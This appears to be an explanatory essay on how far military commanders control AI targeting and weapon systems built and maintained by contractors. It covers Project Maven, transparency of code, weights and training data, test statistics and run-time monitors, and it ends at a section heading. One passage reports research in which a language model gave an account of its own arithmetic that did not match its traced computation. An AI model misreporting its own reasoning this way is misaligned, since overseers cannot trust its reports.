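# Technical knowledge, contracted engineers and a commander's control over military AI systems

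## Command, control and the people around a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence mainly in weapons that find and attack targets without a person picking each one, and in headquarters software that sorts intelligence and suggests targets to an officer. Companies build much of this technology, and their employees often keep it running after a unit takes it into the field. The unit's commander is accountable for how the unit uses it.

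Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, first applied machine learning to drone video. In May 2018 its deputy chief, Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, explained how the team handled mistakes, such as the software labelling a palm tree as a person. According to C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018), an analyst pressed an on-screen button marked "train AI", which saved the video frames on either side of the error. The project sent those frames out of the theatre of war to people who corrected the labels. An algorithm developer then retrained the model and returned a new version, in about a day or less by Floyd's account. In Africa Command, which received the first algorithm, staff retrained it six times in five days.

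An officer who commands such an operations floor may want the software to stop mislabelling palm trees before a mission in three hours. She can tell her analysts to disregard the label or stop using the software altogether. The analysts can also move a slider that sets how confident the software must be before it flags anything. Floyd said that some users might want only detections of 80 per cent or higher, while others might go down to 20 per cent to catch what the eye would miss. But she cannot make the software recognise a palm tree, because nobody under her orders can retrain the model. That has to be done by a company employee somewhere else. Google was an early partner in Maven and withdrew in 2018 after staff protests, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*,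 counted at least 21 private software and AI companies in the development of the targeting system that grew out of the project.

### Command without control, and control without command

Command is a designated officer's lawful authority over assigned forces, with responsibility for what they do. Swain and Pierce (2017), in *The Officer at Work*, define it as held by rank or assignment, so it does not depend on technical skill. In the US military's dictionary, "command and control" is a single term that describes a relation between people. It means the "exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over forces to accomplish a mission (quoted in Cherry and Johnson, *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

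Control over a machine, by contrast, is the ability to set what a system does, watch what it does, and correct or stop it in time to matter. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, requires much the same under the name "controllability", according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Timing is an important part of the definition. If a model comes back a day later, the officer with the palm trees has control over tomorrow's mission but not over the one in three hours.

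She still has command. The U.S. Army's 2019 doctrine on command, *ADP 6-0*, makes commanders "solely responsible and accountable" for what subordinates do with delegated authority. The developer can change what every analyst on her floor sees, but he cannot give any of them an order.

Some writers think this separation is manageable, even useful. Joey Gagnard, a columnist, argues in The Cipher Brief's *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology* that autonomy lets a commander hand control to a machine and keep command. He gives two sample orders, to find the enemy inside a defined area and to find and destroy targets there. Both set a task and a boundary before launch, so the commander in his examples keeps part of the control he says she gives away. Whether anyone can watch the machine or call it back after launch depends on its design and on whether the radio link still works.

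Cherry and Johnson, two officers who taught law at the US Naval War College, compare an autonomous system to a platoon of marines. The platoon's commander tells her marines the mission and its goals, and they work out the rest within their orders and the law. Similarly, the user of an autonomous system knows its task "but not necessarily how the system will perform the task", a phrase they take from the defence writer Paul Scharre. They conclude that existing law and American procedure supply enough command and control. The comparison is fair until something goes wrong. A marine who has misunderstood can explain the mistake and take a new order, but a model that has learned the wrong thing about palm trees needs new settings or retraining, and the person who retrains it may have no duty to obey the commander.

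### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The current definition dates from January 2023 and appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they can select and engage targets without the operator's input. A weapon that attacks only targets or target groups an operator has already selected is "semi-autonomous", even if it tracks and ranks the targets and times the shot. The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that the classification depends on the operator's part in choosing the target, not on how sophisticated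 the technology is.

Other countries have not settled on this definition or any other. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means. States did agree on the basic elements of a definition in September 2026, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, and they meet again in Geneva in November to consider what comes next.

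A recent strike shows why "autonomous weapon" is hard to define. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that people steered the drone towards the station and that onboard software then picked out the object to hit, probably propane tanks. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators based this account on the wreckage, where they found an Nvidia computer and what looked like visual-recognition software. It is unclear whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon, because people selected the target if it was the station, but the software did if it was the tanks. Specialists are unsure even how common such weapons are. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, says that nobody has fielded a drone that manages the entire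 sequence alone, with Russia's V2U the closest, but says a few pages later that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

An AI decision-support system is software that sorts data, proposes targets or drafts options for a human who decides. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir assembles for the Pentagon and which descends from the drone-video project of 2017. A targeting job runs roughly like this:

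1. Computer-vision models scan satellite or drone imagery and draw a yellow box around a possible target.
2. An analyst checks the label, and a user selects the target.
3. The software lists the aircraft or other weapons nearby and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same window.

US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. By March 2026 every American regional command used the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). CSIS reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

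Directive 3000.09 does not cover software of this sort, because a person still authorises the attack. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, think this exemption is a mistake. In their example, analysts receive a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. One target starts to move. An analyst asks for new options using only what is already overhead, and the software proposes a munition with a larger blast radius. An officer, a commander and a military lawyer then weigh that option, but the software has already determined which options they see. Bondar and Mande go further and would count targeting software as an autonomous weapon system once it can select and engage targets without a person. However, Mande and his colleague Gregory Allen write in the Maven explainer that the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigour. Their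 figures are for output and staffing (a targeting cell of about 20 people matching the output of one that drew on more than 2,000 in the Iraq war) and do not measure how often the 20 picked the right target.

### Who can change what

Pentagon policy requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let "commanders and operators" exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force. Several other people also decide how a system behaves. The table shows the usual division of labour, which varies with contracts and access rights.

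| Person | Works for | What this person can do to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Armed forces | Decides whether, where and for what task the unit uses it; sets limits; orders it off |
| Operator | Armed forces | Runs it, changes its settings, reports errors, switches functions off |
| Uniformed engineer | Armed forces | Installs and configures it, traces faults, and changes the software where the force has the access and the rights |
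| Contracted operator | Company | Runs it with the same settings as a military operator, under a contract |
| Field service representative | Company | Installs, maintains and repairs it at the unit; trains users; passes faults to the company |
| Forward-deployed engineer | Company | Works inside the unit or headquarters and changes the software there |
| Developer at the company's offices | Company | Rewrites the source code, retrains the model and issues new versions |

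Only some of these people can access the system's code and the numbers a model learns in training. An operator normally has only the settings and the off switch, but these give more control than it may seem. According to Probasco's interviews, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, the US Army formation that developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises, turned algorithms off when they noticed accuracy slipping. On another occasion, they saw that changing weather was degrading an algorithm that still worked to some extent. They spotted this fault without changing any code, but went to the developers to have it fixed.

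Job titles are a poor guide to who does what. Probasco watched company "field service engineers" teach soldiers and marines to use the system and note down what frustrated them, which is ordinary field service work. The Palantir staff she interviewed had the same title, but their work was closer to that of a forward-deployed engineer. They had served with the corps at its base in North Carolina and on deployments abroad, and told her that being close to the users let them improve the system faster.

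Some soldiers also combine military and technical knowledge. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps's "AI fires officer", was an artilleryman who knew what the algorithms could and could not do and also understood army contracting. He set the goals for each 90-day round of development and brought soldiers with a problem together with companies that might solve it, but the companies wrote the software. Uniformed engineers in the strict sense are still scarce, and guidance of 1 October 2026 orders the Army to expand its career fields in robotics and unmanned systems, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In Ukraine, technical staff can work much closer to the fighting. CSIS says a typical strike by one small drone, Ukrainian or Russian, takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer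 who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack.

"The developer" may also be several companies. In the Maven Smart System, the contractor ECS Federal brought vendors in and dropped them as needs changed, Palantir supplied the interface and workflow software, and Anthropic's Claude has powered the functions that use a large language model. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a government body, took charge of producing computer-vision models in 2022. A commander who sees a wrong answer on her screen may not know whose software produced it, and she usually doesn't manage the contract. The DoD inspector general's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) lists a contracting officer, that officer's representative and a technical monitor as the people who mainly do.

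AI now writes some of the code as well, so even developers may be answerable for instructions they did not write line by line. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that Pentagon rules in force since 8 September 2026 leave development teams fully accountable for code they produce with AI tools. A human must also review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects security or safety.

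### Why the expertise sits in companies

Armed forces once led this field. The American driverless car began as a programme that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2004 to 2007. Commercial investment then became dominant. Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) found that, from 2014 to 2016, the aerospace and defence sector spent only about 15 per cent as much on research worldwide as the information and communication sector. Carmakers outspent defence firms three to one. Few engineers understood both hardware and software, and they moved to the better-funded companies. Google bought Boston Dynamics, at one time the leading American military robotics company, in 2013, and two years later Uber took 40 roboticists from a single centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Disruption Anticipated* also raised the question of whether armed forces might end up leasing critical AI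 services from Google, Amazon or Facebook.

Those spending figures are a decade old and cover whole industries, so they show the direction of the shift better than its present size. The leasing has happened, though with different companies. The Pentagon pays for licences to use the Maven Smart System, whose language-model functions have run on one outside company's model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in 2026 that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", and that putting another company's model on classified networks took a lot of work. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply their technology on those networks.

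Some suppliers are small or young companies. Just under half of the Maven companies that Probasco identified had fewer than 500 employees, and nearly a quarter were less than ten years old. Some worked at a loss or before signing a contract. An armed force could in principle hire engineers itself, and the Army's new career fields are a step in that direction. But even Bondar and Mande, who want the military to own the software that coordinates its drones, expect private industry to build it.

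This leaves the officer on the operations floor with two questions. The first is whether she must understand a system's code to control it, or only needs to know how it behaves, when it fails and how to stop it. The second is whether contracted engineers who run, adjust or repair the system help her correct it in time or make her wait, and who is accountable for the harm if the correction is wrong or comes too late.

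## What can be understood about an AI system

The code of a military AI system does not always show why it behaves as it does, although people who ask to see the code usually expect it to. In Project Maven's drone-video software, for example, no programmer had written an instruction about palm trees that a developer could go back and fix. What the officer on the operations floor can find out about a system depends on which part she examines and whether she is allowed to see it.

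### The layers of a system

Source code is the instructions programmers write. Model weights are the numbers a machine-learning model acquires in training, and they determine most of its behaviour. Training data are the examples the model learns from. Settings are the modes, thresholds, areas, target types and time limits that a user can change in the field. Categories define what counts as a "threat" or a "target". In an image classifier, they are the labels the model can assign and the guidance given to human labellers on when to use each one.

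| Layer | What a reader learns about behaviour | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | How data move through the system, and what happens when a link drops or someone presses stop | The company's developers; uniformed engineers where the force has access |
| Model weights | Almost nothing by eye, though anyone who holds them can run the model on new images and record the results | The company or agency that trained the model |
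| Training data | Which objects, places, seasons and sensors the examples covered, and so where errors are likely | Whoever collected and labelled the data |
| Settings | What the system may do today, where, and at what confidence | The operator and the commander |
| Categories | What the system can call a target, and what it has no name for | Anyone with the list of labels or rules; the labelling guidance is harder to get |

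The best early sign that a learned model will fail is often in its training data. Bharat Patel, who leads AI and data work for defence clients at the consultancy Accenture, told the policy podcast ChinaTalk that much of Maven's early data did not contain the targets the models were supposed to find. The models then did poorly in operations. On another project, Patel's colleagues wanted a model that worked with a tank's thermal sights but found that no recordings existed, so they built a box to collect data and mounted it beside the sensor. Accenture sponsored the episode and has an interest in people believing that data are the hard part. Still, Patel was admitting a failure, and his account of Maven is consistent with the retraining that followed.

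Where a model's training images were taken matters as much as the type of object they show. In a 2026 paper for Congress, ARI, an American AI policy group, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do badly over Russia or Germany because the landscapes differ. An officer could learn this from one line about where the images came from, but not from the source code, which would be the same for a model trained on German images.

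A model's categories are easy to overlook because their labels are ordinary words. If the only labels are "tank", "truck" and "person", the model will label an ambulance as a truck or fail to detect it, and changing the confidence threshold will not produce the label "ambulance". If the model also has a "military vehicle" label, the labelling guidance determines whether a pickup carrying armed men counts as a military vehicle or a truck. A company employee may have written that guidance, and an analyst who sees "military vehicle, 90 per cent" is relying on its definition without having seen it.

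Outsiders see much less of this. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes "internal transparency", what a force's own operators can know about a system, from external transparency, which governments offer sparingly. Israel, for example, has released little about how the target-generation systems it has used in Gaza work. Secrecy has a practical justification, since details of how a system works can show an enemy how to poison its data. Public accounts of fielded systems therefore depend heavily on what officials and companies choose to describe.

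### A rule that an officer can check

Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles, is the standard example of a machine whose behaviour people can understand. ARI groups it with Patriot, the Army's air-defence system, as software built on what the journalist Sydney Freedberg called "deterministic IF-THEN codes". Such code always gives the same output for the same input, and engineers can trace why. ARI acknowledges that these systems have had tragic accidents but argues that investigators could follow the logic that led to them.

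On an Aegis ship, part of that logic takes the form of doctrine statements. These are rules that set out which radar tracks the system should treat as threats and what it should do about them. A simplified one, with invented numbers, might read:

*IF a track is closing on the ship, AND is faster than 600 knots, AND is below 1,000 feet, AND is within 20 nautical miles, AND gives no friendly identification signal, THEN engage.*

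A commander can test this rule on paper. A friendly jet returning at 650 knots and 800 feet, 15 miles out, with a broken transponder meets every condition, so the system would engage it. An enemy missile at 550 knots fails the speed condition, so the system would not engage it. She has found two serious faults without firing anything or calling the manufacturer. She can lower the minimum speed to catch the missile, and she can protect the jet by requiring a person's approval in the sector where friendly aircraft return.

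However, she has done this without reading any source code. The doctrine statement is a setting, which a crew can change without rewriting the software, and it also defines a category, because it specifies what "threat" means on that ship. It relies on a large body of code that might calculate the altitude wrongly or handle two overlapping statements in an unexpected order. She could not detect either problem by reading the rule.

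Reading all the code would be a poor remedy. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter had more than 20 million lines, so even the lower rates would leave roughly 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, and the work took teams of engineers. Some faults also appear only when code that looks correct is used in the real world. According to a retired Air Force general, eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. Testing had missed the problem even though the date line was well known.

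*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of research by the United Nations' disarmament institute, reports that it is unclear how far inspecting code prevents hidden interactions in highly autonomous systems, especially ones that optimise themselves. Many people nevertheless regard code that designers can inspect and alter as a robust safeguard, according to the summary. ARI's contrast between readable old systems and unreadable new ones is therefore slightly too simple. An officer can read an Aegis doctrine statement because it is short and written in terms she uses, but millions of lines of IF-THEN code would not help her in the same way.

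### A classifier with nothing wrong in its code

In a trained image classifier, even short and faultless code tells a reader very little. A toy version of the palm-tree problem shows why. Suppose the software measures two things about each object in a drone video, both on a scale from 0 to 1: how upright and narrow it is (x₁), and how much it moves between frames (x₂). The program computes a score

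s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and turns it into a confidence that the object is a person:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Those two lines are nearly the whole program. The weights w₁, w₂ and b come from training. If the training videos came from a region without palm trees, almost every upright, narrow object in them would be a person, and training might produce w₁ = 6, w₂ = 1 and b = −3. A palm tree with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1 would then score 5.4 + 0.1 − 3 = 2.5, a confidence of 92 per cent. After analysts send back frames of mislabelled trees, retraining might change the weights to w₁ = 2, w₂ = 6 and b = −4.

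| Object | Upright (x₁) | Moving (x₂) | "Person" before retraining | "Person" after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking person | 0.9 | 0.9 | 96% | 96% |
| Palm tree | 0.9 | 0.1 | 92% | 17% |
| Person standing still | 0.9 | 0.1 | 92% | 17% |

Retraining has fixed the error with the palm tree, but the software now misses people who stand still, because they look exactly like trees on these two measurements. The two lines of code did not change, so a reviewer who checked them would have found no fault before or after retraining. The officer's slider cannot separate a motionless person from the palm tree either. Before retraining, a threshold of 95 per cent would have removed both from her screen.

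With three weights, a careful reader can work out what has happened, because a large number on x₁ means that shape has the most influence. Real image classifiers have millions of weights and take in raw pixels, and nobody has labelled one number "upright" and another "moving". A weight that contributes to a correct answer on one image may contribute to an error on the next. Engineers can print out every weight and still be unable to state the rule the model follows.

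The resulting errors can look strange to people. Scharre describes a 2015 experiment in which researchers showed images that looked like static or wavy lines to neural networks, the kind of model that learns from examples in this way. The networks identified the images as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, although they generally identified ordinary objects about as well as people did. The exact figure is weak evidence about current classifiers, since those networks are a decade old, but ARI still warned in 2026 of targeting models that are confident and wrong outside the conditions of their training. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the slider, because a high threshold removes only low-confidence mistakes.

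### What engineers can see inside a model

Besides inspecting a model's numbers, engineers commonly build a second, simpler model that imitates it. They run the original on many inputs and fit a short decision tree or a simple equation to its outputs. For the retrained palm-tree classifier, the result might be a rule that upright, moving objects are people and upright, still objects are not. An officer could read that rule and object to it.

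The weakness is that the engineers have explained the imitation rather than the original network. Marijan points out that such methods only approximate a complicated network and may capture a snapshot of what happens inside it. She cites Babic and colleagues, who call the result an "ersatz understanding". If the imitation agrees with the original on 97 images out of 100, the officer has no particular reason to think the image in front of her is one of the 97. The two are most likely to differ on unusual images.

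Other researchers try to trace the computation itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an earlier relative of the models that have run Maven's language functions. The researchers found internal features that correspond to recognisable concepts, traced how these features influence one another as the model produces an answer, and checked some of the links by altering features and observing how the output changed. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

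An officer who asks the software to explain how it reached an answer may get a plausible but inaccurate account. When the model added 36 and 59, the researchers traced two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the answer and one that worked out the last digit. Asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the one, the method children learn at school. The answer was right, but the explanation did not match what the researchers had traced.

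Work of this kind lets engineers identify, for some outputs, which internal steps contributed. That is more than the phrase "black box" suggests, and it can help a developer find the cause of an error. Engineers cannot use it to certify that a model will never mistake a palm tree for a person, because they trace only particular cases and a deployed model will receive inputs nobody has traced. The work also requires specialists, time and access to the model's weights, and an officer whose mission starts in three hours has none of these.

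In a 2024 article, Wood accepts that explainable AI reflects real virtues of engineering and design, but argues that those virtues matter less in contemporary military deployments, many of which are likely to involve autonomous weapons. This argument is more persuasive for the person using the weapon, who may have no time to read an explanation, than for testers. Testers who know roughly why a classifier succeeds can make a reasoned guess about how it will handle scenes they have not tried, which they can't do from its score on the test images alone.

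### Predictable, understandable, explainable

Policy documents often use "predictability" and "understandability" as if they meant the same thing. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study, Holland Michel (2020) writes that AI should do what people expect it to do (predictability) and that "it must do so for intelligible reasons" (understandability). Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether the outcome is correct or incorrect.

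A classifier with predictable errors may be easier to use safely than one with a higher accuracy score. If a classifier always fails in fog, a commander can keep it switched off until the weather clears. Errors that follow no pattern anyone can find are harder to plan around, even if the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time.

A person may be able to predict a system's behaviour without understanding it, or the reverse. Testers might run a classifier on 10,000 images of desert roads and learn its error rate there very accurately without knowing why it errs. Conversely, an officer may understand an Aegis doctrine statement completely and still not know whether the ship will fire tonight, because that depends on what flies towards it. Scharre makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which he writes are hard to build for city streets because the human operator cannot predict exactly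 when the car must stop or turn.

Explainability is the narrower, more technical term. Marijan uses it to mean having enough technical understanding of how a system works and reaches its decisions to explain them clearly, without reproducing every calculation. She uses "interpretability" for whether a system's operators understand how the model works and the reasoning behind particular decisions. An explanation that satisfies an engineer can be useless to an artillery officer, and vice versa. Many AI researchers instead use "interpretability" for the attempt to trace a model's internal computation.

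None of these is a fixed property that a manufacturer can certify once. Spazian and colleagues note that how well operators can understand and anticipate a system depends partly on the operators and partly on the environment. The Houston classifier's testers may be able to predict its behavior over Houston but not over Germany, although its weights are the same. A system also becomes less predictable to a unit that replaces its trained operators with new ones, even if the software stays the same.

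### Understanding the code, the function and the operation

The claim that a commander must "understand" an AI system can mean several things. Understanding the source code means being able to read it and say what each part does. Understanding the function means knowing which inputs lead to which outputs, and roughly why. Operational understanding means knowing what the system does, under which conditions it fails, what failure looks like, and how to stop the system.

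A programmer who can follow the toy classifier's two lines understands the code. An analyst who knows that the retrained model relies on movement, and so misses people standing still, understands the function, even if she has never seen the equation. The officer has operational understanding if she knows that the software misses motionless people, that it shows no warning when it does, and that she should have someone watch the raw video before a strike.

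Knowledge of the code is still useful, because source code normally determines what a drone does when it loses its radio link, whether the stop button cuts power or only sends a request, and whether the software resizes images correctly before the model receives them. Someone has to check these things, and knowledge of the training data would not help. But that person can pass on the result in a sentence, such as "if the link drops, it circles for ten minutes and lands", which then becomes part of the operator's operational understanding.

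Much of the official and legal guidance asks for knowledge of a system's function and operation. Under *The UK's AI Principles*, Ministry of Defence staff who work with AI should have "a suitable level of understanding of the performance and parameters" of their systems, which is a vague standard. Letendre (2020), a dean at the US Air Force Academy, is more concrete in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a guide to robotics for military lawyers. She suggests asking engineers whether a system's autonomy changes with the mission or the complexity of the environment, how scientists have tested it, and what its maximum level of autonomy will be in use. A lawyer can ask these questions without reading code, but someone with technical knowledge has to answer them.

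Scharre's account of control shows why operational understanding matters. He divides effective control over an autonomous system into two abilities. The first is to predict accurately how the system will behave where it is used, including the conditions under which it will fail. The second is to take corrective action when it behaves differently. The soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps who switched off algorithms as accuracy slipped had much of both abilities.

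Operational understanding is also limited because nobody can list every way a learned system will fail. Autonomous systems need data from their surroundings that match the data their developers built and tested them on, and UNIDIR points out that war makes such data hard to collect. Holland Michel, who wrote the institute's study of the problem, calls their failure modes "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" may be too strong for the palm tree error, which anyone who knew where the training videos came from could have predicted. It better describes failures caused by combinations of weather, camouflage, sensor damage and enemy deception that no tester thought to try.

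ARI wants Congress to make companies record what they do know about a system in a standard "model card" before the Pentagon awards a contract. The card would list the tests performed, representative training data, known failure modes and appropriate uses. With such a card, an officer in Africa Command could have checked whether the training images included palm trees before the software put a box around one.

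## Does control require understanding the code?

An argument that a commander must understand the code of the systems she uses might run like this:

1. To control a weapon, she must be able to foresee its effects.
2. The software determines those effects.
3. So only someone who understands the software can foresee them.
4. Understanding software means understanding its code.
5. So a commander who does not understand the code does not control the weapon.

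An officer who has no idea where the shells will land does not control the gun, and an autonomous weapon's software now determines much of what a gunner's aim used to determine. It does not follow that a commander must understand the software to foresee its effects, because people can foresee a good deal about things they do not understand. The argument that control requires understanding the code also mistakenly equates software with code.

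### How much a commander must foresee

The law of war forbids any attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An attacker cannot make that comparison for a weapon whose effects she knows nothing about. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, uses duties of this kind to define "meaningful human control". Diplomats have debated that phrase for years without agreeing on what it means.

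It is less clear how detailed the foresight has to be. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A platoon commander likewise does not know in advance whom her soldiers will shoot. As Miller puts it, her legal duties rest on her control over the whole operation, not over "each pull of the trigger". With an autonomous weapon, she has to foresee what kinds of thing it may attack and roughly how often it will be wrong.

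She also needs less foresight if she can correct the weapon quickly. In automatic mode the Patriot air-defence system fires unless its operator aborts the launch, so the operator has a chance to catch an error that nobody predicted. If the enemy jams the radio link to a drone, its operator can't correct it, and control depends entirely on what the commander foresaw before launch. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, without publishing the revision, to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Such systems would depend on correction more than today's do, but a human monitor could correct little with only two seconds to object.

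### How far software determines the effects

Recent flight tests support the claim that software determines what a weapon does. In April 2026, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft flew for three hours while control passed between three companies' autonomy software. Gerald Mako describes the flight in *Compliance by Design II* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at West Point. An officer who knew everything about the aircraft's engine and wings could not have predicted from that alone how it would behave when control passed to the next company's software.

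However, the same software can have different effects an hour later. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Should the drones now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation? The software has not changed since launch, but the attack the commander approved is no longer possible.

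A weapon's software determines how it responds to what its sensors pick up. To foresee the weapon's effects, the commander also needs to know what the sensors are likely to pick up, such as refugees on the road, fog or decoys. Her intelligence staff can tell her more about that than the programmer can.

### Whose control the software carries

Tim McFarland, a scholar of weapons law, agrees that software determines a weapon's behaviour but does not think that this removes human control. In a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, he argues that autonomous control is itself a form of human control, because people write the software, whether it contains fixed steps or a procedure for learning. In his view, a force deciding whether to use an autonomous weapon is therefore choosing between a decision that someone makes during the attack and "a human-specified decision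 process defined at an earlier point".

This usefully corrects talk of machines that decide to kill, but it leaves open which people are in control. Programmers, often at a company, specified the process, possibly years before the attack. They decided what counts as a tank, but they could not know that a column of refugees would be on this road tonight, or how much destroying these tanks would matter to the brigade.

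McFarland would say that the commander exercises control by activating the weapon. He accepts that her decision may then be broader and "more policy-like" than the choice of a single target. That is a good answer if she knows roughly which policy she is adopting. But if nobody has told her that the software treats every tracked vehicle as a tank, she decides only when to attack, and the programmer has in effect decided to attack a farmer's bulldozer.

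A reader of the post raised the harder case of a weapon that keeps learning after its programmers have finished. According to the reply, developers would have to restrict in advance what the weapon could learn and verify the learning component as they would any other program. The reply left open whether lawyers would have to review each significant new behaviour or only the learning process. Project Maven's early models did not learn in the field, but an officer who received a retrained version still had reason to ask what had changed.

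McFarland thinks forces should rely on an autonomous weapon system only as far as they can show that it operates within the commander's intent and the law. They can show this with evidence about how the system behaves, without reading its code.

### Foresight from tests and limits

Miller uses the example of an imaginary autonomous weapon that hunts enemy tanks. The commander needs test figures showing how reliably it identifies military targets and how often it mistakes a civilian object for one. Michael Meier, then the senior civilian adviser on the law of war to the US Army's top lawyer, told Miller that a commander should first consider what the weapon's designers built it to do and what testing has shown it can do reliably.

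Miller assumes that this weapon raises slightly more false alarms than a human would. The tanks use main roads, some of which run through towns. The commander can confine the weapon to stretches of road far from any town, choose hours when few civilians drive, and put up roadblocks to keep them out. Suppose the weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 100 for a tank and attacks everything it identifies as a tank. The expected number of mistaken attacks is the error rate multiplied by the number of civilian vehicles it meets.

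| Where and when the weapon operates | Civilian vehicles it meets | Expected mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Road through a town, market day | 400 | 4 |
| Open road, 2 to 4 a.m. | 10 | 0.1 |
| Open road, 2 to 4 a.m., with roadblocks | 1 | 0.01 |

The commander has reduced the expected number of mistakes by a factor of 400 without seeing the code. She has also freed her attack helicopters for the town, where Miller thinks pilots can better tell enemy forces from civilians. Miller argues that if tests had shown that the weapon made far fewer mistakes than people do, choosing it might itself count as a precaution to protect civilians.

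The calculation is only as accurate as the error rate, which is an average and can be much higher for some vehicles. If the testers used only cars and lorries, the rate of one in 100 is weak evidence about tracked harvesters. The weapon might attack nearly every harvester it meets, and in harvest season they might all be out at night.

Establishing a low error rate also takes many trials. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, because that is how many it takes for this chance to fall to 5 per cent when p = 0.001. The result holds only for conditions like those of the trials, and testers cannot assume it also applies to a retrained model.

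Someone also has to monitor the weapon after it enters service, because conditions change. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is tiny and some projects were at an early stage, but the finding still weakens the assumption that commanders will have up-to-date figures.

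### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor, a program that watches a more complicated program while it runs, can contain some of the errors that testers miss. Mako explains that the monitor keeps the autonomous system within limits that testers have validated. If the system is about to cross a limit, the monitor can switch to a backup mode or hand control back to a person. Some developers already build monitors into their autonomy software, following an industry standard, ASTM F3269-21.

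For example, a monitor might keep a drone inside a square of sky by switching to a backup autopilot when the drone crosses a trigger line near the edge. The drone flies at 40 metres per second, the monitor checks its position once a second, and the autopilot needs five seconds to turn it round. In the worst case, the drone crosses the line just after a check and flies on for one second before the next check and five more while it turns, so the line must be at least 40 × (1 + 5) = 240 metres from the edge. An engineer can check this arithmetic and the short program that performs it without understanding the millions of weights in the model that flies the drone. The commander needs to know that the drone will turn back before the edge, and what could stop the monitor from working.

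Jamming, for example, could cause the monitor to fail. Mako warns that electronic warfare can disrupt how a system combines its sensor data, and a monitor that relies on a jammed satellite receiver for the drone's position may not detect that the drone has left the square.

A monitor can also enforce only what it can measure, such as position, height, speed, time or the state of the radio link. It cannot check whether a vehicle the model has labelled a tank is really an ambulance. To do that, it would need a better classifier than the one it is watching, and the commander would face the same questions about that classifier. Monitors and limits on area and time therefore restrict where and when a weapon can make a mistake, but they do little to stop it from misidentifying targets. That may be enough on an empty stretch of desert, but it isn't in a town. Miller accepts that a commander who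 cannot rely on the weapon to tell tanks from civilian vehicles there needs more direct control over its attacks.

### From software to code

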